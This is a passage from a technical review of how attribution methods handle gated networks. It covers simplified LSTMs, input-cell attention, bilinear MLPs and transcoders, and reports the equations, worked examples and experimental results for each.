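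The disagreement does not appear in every study. In Pythia-1B, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* found that RelP and integrated gradients agreed on 44 of the 50 highest-ranked neurons, and both ranked all 18 neurons of the final circuit in their top 35. Two things could explain why this result differs from Li and Subramani's, and the comparison can't separate them. Pythia has no gated MLPs, and the Pythia study pooled scores over many examples of one grammatical task, while Li and Subramani compared scores example by example, which lets in more noise.

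For most tasks, removing either method's circuit hurt the model's performance more than removing a random set of the same size and make-up, but this was weak evidence for a task-specific mechanism. With heads and whole MLP blocks as components, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on average by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit under integrated gradients, and by 5.4 points more under RelP. With single neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 percent of the circuit for any one example. Two methods can select mostly different components and both pass the intervention test, because removing any of many different sets of components makes the model fail.

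## Experiments that change the network instead of the method

The repairs described so far change how credit passes back through the network but leave the network itself unchanged. Other researchers have rebuilt the gated part of the network to remove the difficult step. The rebuilt network may well be easier to explain, but its explanations apply to the original only if both networks reach their outputs in the same way, which requires separate evidence.

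### LSTMs that cannot forget

In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues simplified the LSTM in three stages. The first version still has an input gate and an output gate:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= a_g\,\sigma(W_z x_t + b_z), & i_t &= \sigma(U_i y_{t-1} + b_i), & c_t &= i_t \odot z_t + c_{t-1},\\
o_t &= \sigma(U_o y_{t-1} + b_o), & y_t &= o_t \odot a_h \tanh(c_t).
\end{aligned}
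$$

The constants $a_g$ and $a_h$ only set the scale. The second version drops the output gate, and the third drops the input gate too. Each change removes a particular difficulty:

| Change | Difficulty it removes |
|---|---|
| Forget gate fixed at 1 | Credit for early inputs shrinks at every step |
| Cell input always positive | Positive and negative contributions cancel in the state |
| Cell input reads only the current token | Credit for the signal leaks to earlier steps |
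| Gates read only earlier cell outputs | The current token affects its own gates |
| No output gate | A later token can hide or reveal stored content |
| No input gate | A product remains whose credit someone has to divide |

The second change would prevent the zero scores that LRP produced on Hao's counting network. A cell with positive input cannot count down, so the network would need one cell to count the a's and another to count the b's, and would subtract their outputs. With Hao's step of 0.462 and no other input to either cell, LRP gives the letters of "aba" scores of 0.36, −0.43 and 0.36. On Hao's network, the scores were 0, 0 and 0.43.

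A positive cell input causes what Arras and colleagues call the drift effect. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so every token adds something to the memory. They counter this with negative biases. With $a_g=2$ and a bias of −5, a blank token still adds 0.013, and a hundred of them add 1.3. An input gate held nearly shut by a bias of −4 reduces that total to 0.02, but the version without gates has no input gate to reduce it.

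In the version without gates, the state is a plain sum, $c_T=\sum_t a_g\,\sigma(W_zx_t+b_z)$, so shuffling the tokens does not change the final output. Arras and colleagues argue that this version can still solve sequential problems because different cells can specialize in different time steps. By their equations, this works only if the input itself encodes the time step. Without that information, the network could not learn the subtraction task, because swapping the two numbers changes the answer.

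They used the second version, which has only an input gate, for the moneybag game described earlier. The agent in that game receives its whole reward at the end of an episode, so it is hard to learn which actions earned the reward. LRP distributes the LSTM's prediction of that reward over the steps, and an agent could then learn from these scores as if they were immediate rewards.

Even without the forget gate, the result still depended on the rule for products, because the moneybag acted through the remaining input gate. Signal-take-all missed the moneybag, while the half and proportional rules found both the moneybag and the moves that led to it. A little relevance also stayed in the input gate at the first step. Arras and colleagues did not train an agent on the redistributed rewards, so the demonstration does not show whether the scores help with learning.

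*RUDDER* (2018), the reinforcement-learning method behind this demonstration, can avoid the product rule. Its LSTM predicts the final reward after every step, and each step's score is the change in that prediction. In the three-token erasure example, the outputs after each token are 1, 0.02 and 0.52, so the scores are 1, −0.98 and 0.5. The erasing token's score reflects its full effect, even though the memory has a forget gate.

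However, the scores depend on what the network predicts at each moment. A moneybag gets credit at the moment the agent finds it only if the LSTM then predicts that coins will follow. *RUDDER* also warns that prediction errors can create false contributions. The approach is still in use. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) tests it with a 16-unit LSTM whose forget and output gates are disabled.

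Explaining a redesigned LSTM does not explain a standard LSTM trained on the same task. The standard network may solve the task by forgetting, which the redesigned ones cannot do. Arras and colleagues do not compare the networks' accuracy. They expect that the simpler networks may be able to solve the same problems, perhaps with more memory cells.

### Letting an LSTM cell see earlier inputs

Ismail and colleagues kept all the gates and changed what the cell reads. At step $t$, an ordinary LSTM cell reads only $x_t$. With input-cell attention, it reads a weighted mixture of all inputs so far. If the rows of $X_t$ are the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_t$, the mixture is

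$$
A_t = \text{softmax}\big(W_2\tanh(W_1X_t^{\top})\big), \qquad M_t = A_tX_t .
$$

Each row of $A_t$ is a set of weights that sum to 1, and the experiments average the weighted mixtures into a single vector. The gradient can therefore bypass the long chain of forget gates, but a cell at step 100 has to compute weights for 100 inputs, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the sequence length.

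The test data were the artificial 100-step series from the earlier section on known answers, with the informative block in different places. The table adds a third network, an LSTM with self-attention, which applies the same kind of weighting to the LSTM's outputs instead of its inputs. "Overlap" compares the gradient map with the input.

| Position of the block | Accuracy: LSTM | Accuracy: self-attention | Accuracy: input-cell attention | Overlap: LSTM | Overlap: self-attention | Overlap: input-cell attention |
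|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 53.4% | 100% | 100% | 0.000 | 0.048 | 0.103 |
| Middle | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.000 | 0.048 | 0.124 |
| Late | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.019 | 0.045 | 0.110 |
| Different in each series | 49.1% | 100% | 77.6% | 0.000 | 0.060 | 0.104 |

Input-cell attention removes the bias towards late steps, since the overlap is about the same for every position. It also raises accuracy wherever the plain LSTM falls short. But when the block's position varies between series, input-cell attention reaches only 77.6 percent accuracy, while self-attention reaches 100 percent.

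If the early block covered every feature for 30 steps, a map with ones inside the block and zeros outside it would have an overlap of only about 0.23, because the input contains noise everywhere. An overlap of 0.1 is therefore better than it sounds. A second measure is the distance between the map and the true block, on which a blank map scores 1. For the early block, the LSTM scored 1.006 and input-cell attention scored 0.914, which is only slightly better than a blank map.

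High accuracy alone did not produce a good map. An LSTM that takes the maximum of its outputs over all steps classified 99.9 percent of the early-block series correctly, but its map had an overlap of only 0.002. A good map needs the direct route to the inputs at every step. When Ismail and colleagues applied input-cell attention only to the last ten steps, the map reached further back but still faded. The attention weights are computed from the input and multiply it much as a gate does, so the gradient can misrepresent their effect too.

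The new network's maps cannot explain the plain LSTM on the early-block task, which the plain LSTM never learned. On the brain scans, the explanation partly transferred, because the inputs that the new network's map ranked highest mattered more to the plain LSTM than the inputs that the plain LSTM's own map ranked highest. Removing them also lowered the new network's accuracy by 9.5 percent, so both networks relied on them, but this does not show how the plain LSTM used them.

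### Gated MLPs without the activation function

A bilinear MLP is a gated MLP whose gate has no activation function:

$$
g(x) = (Wx)\odot(Vx).
$$

Without the SiLU, the gate has no flat region and cannot saturate. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use the fact that every output of such a layer is a sum of products of two inputs, which one symmetric matrix $Q$ describes completely. An eigendecomposition of $Q$ then rewrites the output as a weighted sum of squares:

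$$
x^{\top}Qx = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i^{\top}x)^2 .
$$

Each eigenvector $v_i$ is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the pattern raises or lowers the output. Finding these patterns does not require running the network on data.

Take a unit that multiplies two inputs, $x_1x_2$. Its matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere. The eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, so

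$$
x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2 .
$$

For $x_1=3$ and $x_2=2$, the two terms are 6.25 and −0.25, which sum to 6. For $x_1=3$ and $x_2=0$, they are 2.25 and −2.25, which cancel. The unit detects whether both inputs are present with the same sign.

Pearce and colleagues found the same structure in a small language model trained on children's stories. One output feature, which responds to negated words such as "not good", has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). A sentiment word alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel, while a negation together with the word activates the positive one. Values computed from these two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, or 0.76 for large activations. They picked this example by hand, but in larger models two eigenvectors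 also approximated most features well, with correlations above 0.75.

The eigendecomposition identifies patterns but does not divide credit between $x_1$ and $x_2$. For a single bilinear layer without biases, the half rule gives input $i$ the same score as integrated gradients and the Shapley value, both with a zero baseline. That score is $x_i(Qx)_i$, which is 3 for each input in the example. The scores can differ again with two bilinear layers, which can compute $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the product for which the half rule and integrated gradients gave different scores earlier.

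Bilinear models are only slightly less accurate. In Pearce and colleagues' models of about 30 million parameters, the bilinear version reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU after the same number of passes through the data. SwiGLU needed 6 percent fewer passes to match the bilinear result. With equal training time, the losses were nearly equal (1.337 and 1.336) because the bilinear layer runs faster. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports a similar difference for models of 500 million parameters, which needed about 4 percent more data, although these models also had modified attention. Its author's estimate ranges from 15 percent worse to 10 percent better.

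*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) objects that deployed models still use gated MLPs with an activation, so a bilinear model has to be trained from scratch. Pearce and colleagues had already tried converting a trained model instead, which takes less compute. They gradually changed the SiLU in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, into a linear function over 120 million tokens of text, then trained the model on 280 million more. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than after the same training with the SiLU left in place. This is encouraging for converting existing models, but they did not test whether the converted model still computed its answers the way the original did.

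A public challenge asked researchers to work out the hidden rule behind an image classifier's labels. The eigendecomposition does not work on the challenge's network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same labels. One of the new network's eigenvectors showed that the labels depended on similarity to a particular handwritten "1" or to its negative image. This identified the rule, but the original network could have computed the labels in a different way.

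The bilinear analysis approximates an unmodified SwiGLU unit fairly well when the gate is open, but badly when it is closed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that a gated neuron with a large activation is roughly bilinear and responds to the sum or the difference of its two weight vectors, the same two directions as in the example above. With a gate input of 3 and a signal of 2, SwiGLU gives 5.7 and the plain product gives 6. With −3 and −2, the plain product is again 6, but SwiGLU gives only 0.28 because the gate is nearly closed.

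### Transcoders in place of gated MLPs

Changing a large model's layers and retraining it is expensive. A transcoder leaves the model as it is and imitates one MLP at a time. It is a wide layer that reads the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output while using only a few of its units, called features, for any token:

$$
\hat y = \sum_s a_s\,d_s, \qquad a_s = \text{ReLU}(e_s^{\top}x + b_s).
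$$

Here $e_s$ is the direction that feature $s$ reads and $d_s$ is the direction it writes. To explain a prediction, researchers replace every MLP with its transcoder and hold the attention weights and normalization divisors constant. The model is then linear around the given prompt (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The contribution of feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is the activation $a_s$ times the fixed linear effect of $d_s$ on what $t$ reads. This calculation does not use the original gates.

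The transcoders do not predict perfectly, so researchers add each one's remaining error as a constant. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the resulting model behaves exactly like the original, but only on the given input. The added constants guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features are right. Each constant contains whatever its transcoder missed, and the method attributes none of that to earlier features.

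A transcoder can match a gated unit on all its training data and still misrepresent it. Suppose the unit multiplies a gate $g$ by a signal $s$, and both are always 0 or 1 in training. A single transcoder feature, $\text{ReLU}(g+s-1)$, then matches it perfectly. When both inputs are 1, $g$ and $s$ each get a score of 1, as they would under gradient × input on the original unit. Their total exceeds the output by 1, and the bias offsets this with a score of −1. When the gate is 0 and the signal is 1, the feature is off and every score is 0, although setting the gate to 1 would change the output to 1. Outside the training data, at $g=2$ and $s=3$, the feature outputs 4 and the unit outputs 6.

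Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, produced such a mismatch in training. The original layer computed the absolute value of each input separately. One input made up 5 percent of the training data, and the transcoder learned an extra feature, absent from the original layer, that detected this input as a whole and produced its answer. The extra feature disappeared when Olah also penalized differences between the two layers' Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Olah presents the result as preliminary, and the layer had no gates.

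An attribution through the transcoder uses the transcoder's derivatives, so its Jacobian should be compared with the original MLP's. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this on real models with gated MLPs, using the cosine between the two Jacobians, which is 1 when they are the same up to scale. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine was only about 0.3. Keeping only the most active of the original neurons, which requires no training, did as well or better across the late layers. Olah does not expect even a good transcoder to match perfectly, because some of the MLP's derivatives are probably side effects of neurons that serve several purposes. Still, with a cosine of 0.3, an attribution through the transcoder could differ a lot from one through the original MLP.

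Nearly all of the alignment came from features that copy a single neuron. Alignment was about 0.3 for these features alone and about 0.05 for the rest. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Such copies typically made up around half or more of all feature activations two thirds of the way through the model. In Gemma 3, the share rose from 58 percent in the smallest model to 83 percent in the largest.

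The other features also depended more on chance. Two transcoders with a million features each, trained from different random starting points, had only about 22,000 features in common, and roughly half of these were copies of neurons. A feature that appears in one run and not in the next is unlikely to describe something specific in the MLP. However, another type of transcoder had a substantial number of recurring features that were not copies, which the paper does not explain.

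Transcoders also changed the model's next-word probabilities more than a comparable set of neurons did when each replaced the MLPs without error terms. Yet the transcoders reproduced each MLP's output more accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear map to correct the result. This somewhat favours the neurons, because the map was trained partly to preserve the model's probabilities. Without it, the neurons did worse.

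Other results are more favourable to transcoders:

- *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a network whose true MLP computation is known by construction. The transcoder's output directions were 53 percent more similar to the true ones than those of a sparse autoencoder, which learns features from the MLP's output alone.
- *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that adding a linear shortcut from the transcoder's input to its output reduces the damage to the model's predictions.
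- Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded to its phrase in 76 percent of cases, while single neurons almost never did.

Transcoders can therefore make some concepts easier to find, even if they do not show how the MLP computes them.

The features of a cross-layer transcoder can write to the outputs of their own MLP and all later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a small logical network with a known mechanism, such transcoders can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps. The outputs still match, but the explanation omits the intermediate steps. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a model with all its MLPs replaced by cross-layer transcoders makes the same top prediction as the original on only about half of ordinary text prompts. That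 figure is not specific to gated MLPs.

The alternative is to trace circuits through the original neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as the features of sparse autoencoders. Tracing through them avoids imitation error, but the calculation must again include the gated product, which both that paper and Shabalin and Piotrowski handle with RelP and its half rule.
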